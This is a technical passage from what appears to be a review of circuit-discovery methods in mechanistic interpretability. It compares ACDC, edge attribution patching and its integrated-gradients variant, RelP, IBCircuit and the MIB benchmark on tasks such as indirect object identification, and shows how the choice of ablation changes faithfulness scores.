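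| Main components | Heads that detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name | Heads that carry the start year to the last position, and MLP blocks that favour later years | Vary by model; in Pythia-1B, neurons that detect plural subjects and a head that carries this information to the verb |

### Why these tasks became standard

Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, and there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a behaviour that the model doesn't have. A test task therefore has to be easy enough for GPT-2 small, which rules out most of the tests people now give language models. Mueller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92% on indirect object identification, but only 6% on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, 10% on subtraction and 0% on addition. Hanna and colleagues left out several published tasks because GPT-2 small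 could not do them well enough. In one of the six tasks they kept, the model has to name a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). They had to drop every prompt on which GPT-2 small did poorly, which left 198.

The prompts are also easy to get. Hanna and colleagues used the original researchers' public code to generate 1,000 sentences each for indirect object identification and greater-than, and took 2,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from Newman and colleagues' dataset.

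Someone has to write the corrupted prompts for each new task. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to its usual tasks. Their software library, CircuitKIT, can build pairs of original and corrupted prompts from a user's own data. It contains thirteen discovery methods, seven of which they had validated only on indirect object identification in GPT-2.

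The reference circuits also drew researchers to these tasks. People had taken months to find those circuits by hand, so a researcher with a new automated method could test whether it found the same ones in minutes.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues introduced this kind of test along with a method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the patching experiments that earlier researchers had chosen one by one. It works as follows:

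1. Start with the full graph and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and let the edge carry its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's output from the original output. If the change is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next node. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

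The distance in step 3 is normally the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL divergence = Σ p(y) × log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p(y) is the full model's probability for token y, q(y) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the partly pruned model has a divergence of 0.200. The method removes an edge if deleting it raises the divergence to 0.204, because the increase is less than τ, but keeps the edge if deleting it raises the divergence to 0.230.

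ACDC compares each deletion with the graph as pruned so far, so many small losses can add up to a large one. The order of the tests can also matter. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, deleting the first changes little, so ACDC drops it and then has to keep the second. ACDC also has to run the model for every edge it tests. One ACDC run on indirect object identification took 8 minutes on a data-centre GPU, using a simplified graph that did not separate each head's three inputs. Some larger runs took several hours.

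Conmy and colleagues scored the results by treating discovery as a classification problem, in which each edge either belongs to the reference circuit or does not. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of reference edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing.

The ACDC paper compared its method with two others adapted from research on shrinking networks. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve for edges, with corrupted prompts supplying the replacement values. Each method was set either to preserve the model's full output, measured by KL divergence, or to maximise the task's own score.

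| Method | Indirect object, KL divergence | Indirect object, logit difference | Greater-than, KL divergence | Greater-than, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Head Importance Score | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.706 |

ACDC ranks first on both tasks with KL divergence and last on both with the task's own score, partly because some components work against the correct answer. Deleting a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so a search for the highest logit difference will always delete it. KL divergence measures any change from the original output, but even with this metric ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges and included heads outside the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

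The paper's best-known result comes from a run on greater-than, in which ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they included all five types of component in that circuit. But the reference circuit has 262 edges by Conmy and colleagues' count, so ACDC missed about three quarters of it. The run also used probability difference, the setting in which ACDC's area was only 0.461. ACDC can do well at one threshold even if its average over all thresholds is poor, but someone studying a new task would have no reference circuit to help them find that threshold.

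On indirect object identification, a run with KL divergence kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the reference circuit. The run used 50 prompts from one template.

The area under the curve can also overstate a method's accuracy, because so few edges belong to the reference circuit. On greater-than, wrongly including 1% of the edges outside the reference circuit barely lowers the area, but it adds more than 300 edges to a circuit that should have 262.

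### Edge attribution patching

Testing every edge separately becomes impractical in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt s, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. L is the loss, usually the task's score multiplied by −1. The gradient ∇ᵥL(s) is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to v. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this gradient to estimate the resulting change in the loss. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are.

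The estimate fails if the slope at the clean prompt is unrepresentative. For example, a score might equal an activation z until z reaches 1, then stay at 1 as z increases further. If z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the slope at z = 2 is zero, so EAP's estimate of the edge's effect is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of a model's inputs, to solve this zero-gradient problem. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

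EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), summed over k = 1 to m

In this formula, s and s′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors the model starts from. The model can run on a blend of these vectors, such as 40% "keys" and 60% "key", even though no actual sentence corresponds to that blend. With m = 5 in the imaginary example, the method measures the slope at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the mean slope of 0.4 by the change of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

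Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss. EAP uses the gradient on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is 0 for every edge.

EAP-IG takes little extra computation. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes it about five times as slow as EAP, but they found that three were enough. A simpler variant that averages the slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of their six tasks. The intermediate points helped only on subject-verb agreement, so most of the improvement over EAP seems to come from measuring the slope somewhere other than the clean prompt.

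### Results on the three tasks

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge but don't select which edges form the circuit. Hanna and colleagues built each circuit backwards from the logits, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. They then pruned components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, because a component with only corrupted inputs contributes nothing. They hoped to find circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

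For comparison, they also built circuits from actual activation patching scores, which took far longer to compute. EAP and EAP-IG estimate these scores, so the comparison shows how much the approximation degrades the circuits.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Levels off near 0.6 | Levels off near 0.6 | Quickly rises above 0.8 |
| Greater-than | About 0.1 below EAP-IG in small circuits | Better than EAP | Not clearly better than EAP-IG |
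| Subject-verb agreement | Fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoids the failure | Avoids the failure |

The benefit of using EAP-IG instead of EAP is different on each of the three tasks. On indirect object identification, EAP-IG does no better than EAP. Both fall well short of real patching when the loss is logit difference, but this shortfall does not appear with KL divergence. On greater-than, EAP-IG does modestly better than EAP.

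On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave high scores to many attention heads but too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block. Many heads in its circuits therefore had no incoming edges and had to be pruned. This pruning removed every edge from the circuits that started with 100 and 200 edges. Testing EAP only on the two tasks with a reference circuit would not have revealed this problem.

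Averaging the slopes makes EAP-IG a better approximation than EAP only in some respects. Its scores correlate more strongly with real patching scores (above 0.8 on every task), but its average error is hardly smaller, and EAP ranks the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG is better at picking out roughly the 50 most important edges, and most of the others hardly matter to a circuit.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG again did better wherever the methods differed noticeably, but the complete failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur. They used only 100 prompts per task and did not test very small circuits, where such a failure would be most likely.

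### Recovering the answer key, or reproducing the behaviour

Hanna and colleagues showed that an EAP circuit can overlap heavily with one found by hand and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference nodes for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%. EAP had looked reliable before this comparison because Syed, Rager and Conmy had found in 2023 that its circuits overlapped heavily with those found by hand.

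Counting shared nodes ignores how the nodes are connected, and a name mover has nothing to copy without the right inputs. It also gives every component the same weight, even though a circuit may work without some components and fail without others. The reference circuit for indirect object identification makes this worse because it contains no MLP blocks, so a method can match it while leaving out the first MLP block, whose ablation reverses the model's preference between the two names.

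Counting shared edges would be only a partial solution, because a circuit with more overlap can still be less faithful. On subject-verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shares more edges with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's does, but is much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think this is probably because EAP's circuit is missing a single edge into the first MLP block.

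The circuits used as answer keys are uncertain, especially their edges. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads, such as from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. To list the edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the other and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually.

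For greater-than, Conmy and colleagues had to decide which of the early components that influence where the heads attend to include in the circuit. Together, these components would have made up more than half of it, so they included only the early MLP blocks. With a different decision, ACDC's 68 edges would have been a different share of the total. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their answer keys probably contain unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

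However, faithfulness can't entirely replace comparison with a reference circuit. Many different circuits can be equally faithful, and a high score can come from errors that cancel out, as it probably did for Wang and colleagues' naive circuit of 13 heads. Comparing that circuit with the reference circuit would have shown that the backup and negative heads were missing.

Hanna and colleagues agree. They suggest that overlap could measure completeness if the hand-found circuit is assumed to be complete, but they are wary of assuming this. The circuit for indirect object identification failed Wang and colleagues' own greedy test of completeness. Low overlap with it may mean that a method missed something, or that it found something the researchers missed.

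Comparing a method's circuits with the reference circuits can still show which known components the method tends to miss, as it did with ACDC and the negative heads. The comparison is much less useful for ranking methods. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG recovered the reference circuits about as well as EAP on indirect object identification and better on greater-than. Overlap would therefore have put the two methods in a reasonable order, but it would not have revealed that some of EAP's circuits don't work at all.

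### Newer methods on the same tasks

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) is designed to give better estimates than EAP without the extra passes that EAP-IG needs. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing an output back to its inputs. RelP treats certain quantities as fixed during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream. This removes much of the curvature that makes ordinary gradients misleading. The user has to choose suitable propagation rules for each model architecture.

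The RelP paper compares RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each model, it measures the correlation between each method's estimated effects and those from activation patching. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. RelP's improvements were large for MLP outputs and the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs, which matter because the reference circuit for this task consists of attention heads.

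This experiment tests whether a fast method reproduces the results of a slow one, not whether it matches an answer key or finds faithful circuits. The slow method, activation patching, is also flawed because it scores each edge or component by itself, so it can't predict the effect of removing several together. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits built from exact patching scores were among the best for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small but poor on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Part of the explanation may be that they used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow.

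Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP more directly on subject-verb agreement, using Pythia-70M, the sparse autoencoder features from Marks and colleagues, and prompts that contained a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful when the circuits consisted of neurons. The researchers also measured completeness without a known circuit for comparison. They ablated the circuit and checked how much of the behaviour the rest of the model could still produce, which should be none if the circuit is complete.

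Another line of work drops the assumption that one can score components separately. IBCircuit, from Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, trains a weight λ between 0 and 1 for every component or edge at the same time. Each component's output h becomes a mixture of signal and noise:

new output = λh + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's normal output. Training favors weights that add as much noise as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. Components that keep a high λ form the circuit. The method finds the circuit without corrupted prompts, although Bian and colleagues still used them to test the results.

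How IBCircuit ranks against other methods depends on the task and on whether the circuit is made of whole components or edges. For components, it recovered the reference circuit for indirect object identification better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and attribution patching, but did worse than ACDC on greater-than. For edges, it found small circuits that performed better than those from ACDC and EAP on both tasks.

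Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. This explanation is not very convincing, because the training only compares the circuit's output with the model's and never uses the list of correct answers. The edge version also does well on the same task. A more likely reason is that the component version adds noise only to attention heads, while MLP blocks perform most of the computation in greater-than. Whatever the cause, reporting only one of the two tasks would have given a misleading picture of the method.

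Indirect object identification is still used for such comparisons. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) test GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B on it and on acronym prediction, in which the model supplies the last letter of an acronym. They remove the circuit from the model and measure the loss in performance, instead of keeping the circuit and removing everything else. In GPT-2, removing the roughly 40 nodes selected by activation patching lowered accuracy on indirect object identification by 71%, though results varied widely between runs. Removing a similar number selected by attribution patching with integrated gradients lowered it by only 0.2%.

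Integrated gradients had been one of the strongest methods in earlier tests of faithfulness. Those results are not directly comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues, who select heads and single MLP neurons, because the earlier tests selected edges. Redundancy could also produce such a difference, since removing a faithful circuit may do little harm if backup components take over.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

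By 2025, papers on discovery methods differed in their prompts, ablations, scores and circuit sizes, so their results were hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardize all four. Its circuit track uses the two measures introduced earlier: the area under the faithfulness curve (integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR; higher is better) and the curve's distance from 1 (integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD; 0 is best).

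The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a threshold, which removes the problem seen with ACDC. For indirect object identification, they can use 10,000 prompts to find circuits, 10,000 to adjust their method and 1,000 for public testing. They then upload their circuits, and the benchmark's organisers score them on 1,000 private prompts with new names and objects.

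Mueller and colleagues chose indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They added two little-studied kinds of multiple-choice question, about the colours of objects and about school science, because they worried that repeated work on the same tasks leads to methods that improve only on a narrow set of prompts.

They don't explain why they left out greater-than and subject-verb agreement, but the benchmark's design suggests possible reasons. Its score is the logit difference between the correct answer to the original prompt and the correct answer to the corrupted one, so each prompt needs a single correct answer. Differences between tokenisers would also have been a problem for greater-than. The benchmark already leaves out Gemma and Qwen on arithmetic because these models split numbers into digits.

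In its first results, EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Circuits made of whole components did badly, because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. In late 2025, Arad and colleagues reported the results of the community competition, in which three teams entered eight methods. The next table compares some of these methods with EAP and EAP-IG on the private prompts for indirect object identification.

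| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| EAP-IG with improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring of whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

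The combination averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. An edge can seem helpful on some prompts and harmful on others, so the improved edge selection recalculates the scores on many random samples of the training prompts and discards edges whose scores keep changing sign. The last method scores complete routes from the input to the logits instead of separate edges.

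No single set of circuits could achieve both of the scores reported for, for example, EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, but the same edge scores can yield different circuits depending on how the edges are selected. Selecting the edges with the highest positive scores gives a circuit that outperforms the model, whereas selecting by absolute value also keeps edges that work against the correct answer.

CMD barely separates the methods on GPT-2 small, partly because of how it weights circuit sizes. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and were perfect from 5% onwards, its CMD would be only about 0.035. EAP's collapse on subject-verb agreement, which lasted until about 3% of the edges, could therefore barely affect its CMD. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits below 2%, since people can hardly make sense of a circuit with thousands of edges.

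The methods differ much more on Qwen-2.5 than on GPT-2 small, on the same task. EAP falls well behind EAP-IG. The method that scores whole paths ties for the best CMD on GPT-2 small but gets 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 for random edges. Researchers most often test new methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but success there did not carry over even to another small model.

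## How the choice of replacement activations changes the result

The comparisons of discovery methods applied one test to different circuits, but researchers can also vary the test on a single circuit. The hand-found circuit for indirect object identification is the best one for this because several teams have scored it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the circuit's 26 heads, left the MLP blocks running, and replaced the output of every other head in three ways. The table lists their results with two earlier ones.

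| Source | Replacement values | Circuit's score as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mean over about seven ABC prompts per template | 87% |
| Conmy and colleagues | One ABC prompt, applied to edges | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mean over 128 ABC prompts | 95.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One ABC prompt | 64.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned constants | 90.6% |

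*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the learned constants, which replace each ablated component's output with one vector that is the same for every prompt. In the version that Mueller and colleagues describe, this vector starts as the component's mean output and is then trained to minimize the model's loss on the task. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the constants to bring the circuit's whole output distribution close to the model's. The constants may score lower than the means because this training does not target the logit difference. Another possible reason is that each constant is shared across all templates and token positions, whereas the means are specific to each template and position.

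Zhang and colleagues report normalised faithfulness, while the two earlier scores are plain ratios, but this difference should hardly matter for the 26 heads. If every head's output is a constant or comes from ABC prompts, no information about the original two names reaches the last position. The average logit difference between the names is then about 0, so subtracting it to normalise the score changes almost nothing. The fall from 0.956 to 0.644 is therefore a real loss of about 1.1 logits, which cuts the odds in favour of the right name to about a third of their previous value.

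### Varying one test

Miller and colleagues list six choices in such a test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values to use, at which token positions to intervene, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

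One can test whether a circuit is sufficient by restoring its components in a corrupted run or by ablating everything else in a clean run, but the two tests are not equivalent. If one restores whole components, their clean values can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Ablating all those edges in a clean run prevents this.

Miller and colleagues then varied Wang and colleagues' test of the 26 heads.

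| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one ABC prompt instead of a mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token position assigned to each head | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

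Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

The result for edges is the most awkward because the edge test best fits Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions. Ablating all other edges at those positions gives a median well over 100%. The reference circuit has no edges between the name movers and the negative name movers, so the test cuts that connection. The negative name movers may do less harm when they don't receive the name movers' output.

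The number of ABC prompts also helps explain the first table. Taking a mean over a single prompt is the same as resampling, so the two methods differ in how many prompts they average over. The score rises with this number, from 64% with one prompt to 87% with about seven and 96% with what appears to be 128 per template. These figures come from two studies, so other differences may contribute.

Miller and colleagues found similar shifts in two other circuits. One completes Python docstrings, the notes that describe a function's arguments, in a four-layer model with no MLP blocks. The researchers who found it had ablated whole heads with resampled values. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean values than with resampled ones. Separating token positions also changed its score considerably, and the low scores suggest that the model does relevant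 computation at positions outside the circuit.

The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model reduces accuracy to about 33%, as expected from guessing. Resampling the entire model reduces it to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model outputs that athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but did far better under mean ablation. This does not refute the original research, because its goal was to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

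Mean ablation can be the stricter test. Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a docstring circuit with 500 edges, which had a faithfulness of 0.651 with means and 0.842 with resampled values.

### What each replacement leaves in place

To see where such differences come from, suppose that a circuit for indirect object identification leaves out one name mover head, and that all contributions to the logit difference simply add up. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this head contributes 1 to the full model's logit difference of 3.5.

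| Source of the replacement | What the omitted head writes | Circuit's logit difference | Fully ablated model | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over ABC prompts from the same template | A faint mixture of many names | 2.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| One ABC prompt | "Alice", for example | 2.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Third name at S2 | "Mary" and "John" about equally | 2.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| IO at S2 | "John" | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.71 |

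In the last row, the omitted head pushes the output towards the wrong answer, so the circuit's plain ratio is only 43%. Normalising fully corrects for this, but only because the contributions in the example are additive.

In a real model, components also use each other's outputs. For example, an early head outside the circuit may act at the position of "Mary", which the name movers later attend to for the recipient's name. With a mean over ABC prompts, this head supplies information about an average first name. With one ABC prompt, it supplies information about "Alice", which conflicts with the vector for "Mary" at the same position. With either S2 swap, it supplies the same information as in the clean run, because nothing before S2 has changed.

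There is some evidence that this matters for the 26 heads. Zhang and colleagues traced an effect of five first-layer heads at this position, where the reference circuit ablates all five. The heads' outputs change the keys that the name movers use to find the recipient. The ABC prompts in that study could also contain different places and objects, another source of conflicting information. The conflicting information probably explains part of the fall to 0.644, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

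Averaging can also help a circuit by avoiding extreme values. Suppose a later component works if some input is at least 1 and fails if it is 0. If that input is 0 on half the ABC prompts and 2 on the other half, replacing it with the mean of 1 makes the component work every time, while resampling makes it fail half the time.

The S2 swaps preserve the most information from the original prompt, so a circuit tested with them only has to include the part of the mechanism from S2 onwards. ABC values remove the information about both names but keep the information that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information.

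*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the score under resampling as an upper bound on how well a circuit would do alone. This makes sense insofar as the rest of the model still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common. But the score can be higher under other ablations, and for the 26 heads it is much higher under mean ablation.

### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts determines a correct circuit only in combination with a choice of ablation and score. Their clearest example uses Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the true mechanism is known. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

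In this model, an attention head in the second layer uses the edge from the input only to get each token's position. The third token is third in every prompt, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information and shows that the edge is essential. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

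Conmy and colleagues had used an answer key that included this edge but had run their discovery methods with resampled values, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the key by removing the edges that are not needed when values are resampled. They also adapted Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

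The same reasoning applies to indirect object identification. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, and mean ablation if that expectation is taken as given.

This argument explains the difference between zero ablation and the other methods well, but it explains the gap between 0.956 and 0.644 less convincingly. Replacing activations with an ABC mean or with those from a single ABC prompt removes the same information about the original names and preserves the same sentence structure. The task is therefore much the same in both tests, but the circuit has to withstand different amounts of interference.

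The choice between means and paired prompts changes the task. In a coding example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. Replacing activations with a mean over prompts with different variable names removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. The paper therefore describes mean ablation as much better at producing complete circuits. It also reports other researchers' objections that an average can be unlike any activation the model normally produces, can affect the score unpredictably, and can remove variation that the model needs.

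### Effects on discovery methods

If the ablation changes which components look necessary, it should also change which circuits an automated method finds. Conmy and colleagues call the methods they tested "very sensitive to the corrupted distribution". They repeated their experiments, replacing activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for edges.

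| Task | ACDC, corrupted prompts | ACDC, zeros | Subnetwork Probing, corrupted prompts | Subnetwork Probing, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Tracr, share of x | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

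Replacing activations with zeros makes both methods worse on the three language tasks and better on the two compiled programs. This is probably due in large part to how the answer keys were made. Researchers found the language circuits mainly by patching between prompts, while the keys for the compiled Tracr programs contain the edges that zero ablation requires. Each method does best with the kind of ablation used to make the key, so these results are not evidence that either kind is better.

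The result also depends on the score used to evaluate circuits. When Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits with a high logit difference on indirect object identification, some small circuits scored above 15, while the full model scores about 4. They also tried to match the model's logit difference, but the value swung between 1.5 and 5.0 during one run. Once a circuit scores above the model, this kind of search starts to discard components it would otherwise keep, so the result depends even more on the order in which it tests the edges. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed of the scores they tried, although it worked less well on the docstring task.

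### Advice on patching

For finding important components one at a time, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing a word with another ordinary word rather than adding random noise to its embedding. They also recommend measuring logit difference rather than probability.

Their best evidence against using noise comes from the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads give the IO an average attention of 0.58. Replacing S2 with the IO only switches the two names' roles, so the heads keep working normally and attend to the other name. With noise at S2, they attend almost equally to the IO (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the entire logit difference after a word swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise seems to disturb the name movers by some other route too, which makes the S-inhibition heads look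 less important than they are.

The evidence from greater-than is weaker. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and scored by probability or KL divergence, they detected five of the seven heads in the main reference circuit. They also detected heads 6.1 and 7.11, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found to help with number sequences. When they changed the start year to 01 instead, they detected at most four of the seven. They nevertheless describe the noise results as inconsistent with earlier findings. The two corruptions appear to differ most when scored by logit difference, here the sum of all correct logits minus the sum of all wrong ones. That measure is unreliable for greater-than because the numbers of correct and wrong answers differ.

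Noise also distorts results in different directions in different settings, so researchers can't correct for it afterwards. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important MLP layers stand out two to five times as strongly as word replacement did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, word replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

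They argue against probability because it can't fall below 0, so a harmful component can lower it only slightly if the corruption has already made the right answer improbable. After the IO replaces S2, the original answer has an average probability of 0.03. Restoring head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowers this by 0.022, just too little to count as detected. With an ABC prompt the probability is only 0.0005, and neither negative name mover is detectable. Both are detectable with logit difference, which has no such floor.

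Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference and Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence, but these preferences do not really conflict, because the two metrics suit different uses. Logit difference is useful for measuring how much one head helps or hurts the correct answer. It is a bad target for a search, as ACDC showed when it used logit difference and failed to recover the negative heads.

The advice on patching rules out some poor tests but doesn't specify which words to replace. An S2 swap and new names at IO and S1 both produce ordinary sentences, but they detect different heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several such corruptions. This is sensible when looking for components, because the findings can be combined, but scores for a finished circuit are harder to combine.

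### Reporting several ablations, or one exact claim

One response is to repeat the test with several ablations and check whether the conclusion holds. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the effects of removing circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, and reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of attention heads made the models return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for the individual prompt.

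Such agreement is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on an arbitrary replacement. But both studies removed selected components and left the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test keeps the selected components and ablates the rest, which is usually most of the model, so the replacement values have far more influence. Consistent with this, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that circuits that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges.

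When the results disagree, as with 0.956, 0.644 and 0.906 for the 26 heads, reporting all of them at least keeps readers from taking any one as *the* faithfulness of the circuit. Readers still can't tell from the three numbers alone whether the circuit is good, because that depends on which test fits the claim one wants to make.

"Circuit Condensation" takes its replacement activations from corrupted prompts throughout and says that its circuits need not work if everything else is set to zero. This warning is necessary because, under mean ablation, its docstring circuit for Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.92, but those for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00. Comparing the sizes of these circuits is still fair because the paper applies the same ablation to all of them, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the parts of the model that complete docstrings.

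Miller and colleagues also want the test to match how the circuit is described. If a circuit is made of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the researcher still has to choose the replacement values.

A shared benchmark can fix the replacement activations, which makes scores comparable but favours circuits that suit the chosen ablation. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits from Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. They had chosen the circuits' size by their score under ABC resampling. On indirect object identification, these circuits had a faithfulness of 1.002 under resampling, the closest to 1 of the four kinds of circuit in the study. Under mean ablation they scored 1.486, the furthest from 1.

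## Whether the circuits match the model on single prompts and on its errors

The scores compared so far are averages over many prompts, whatever the ablation, and a circuit can match the model's average while answering individual prompts differently. The table shows invented logit differences for six indirect object prompts. A negative value means the giver's name scores higher than the recipient's.

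| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
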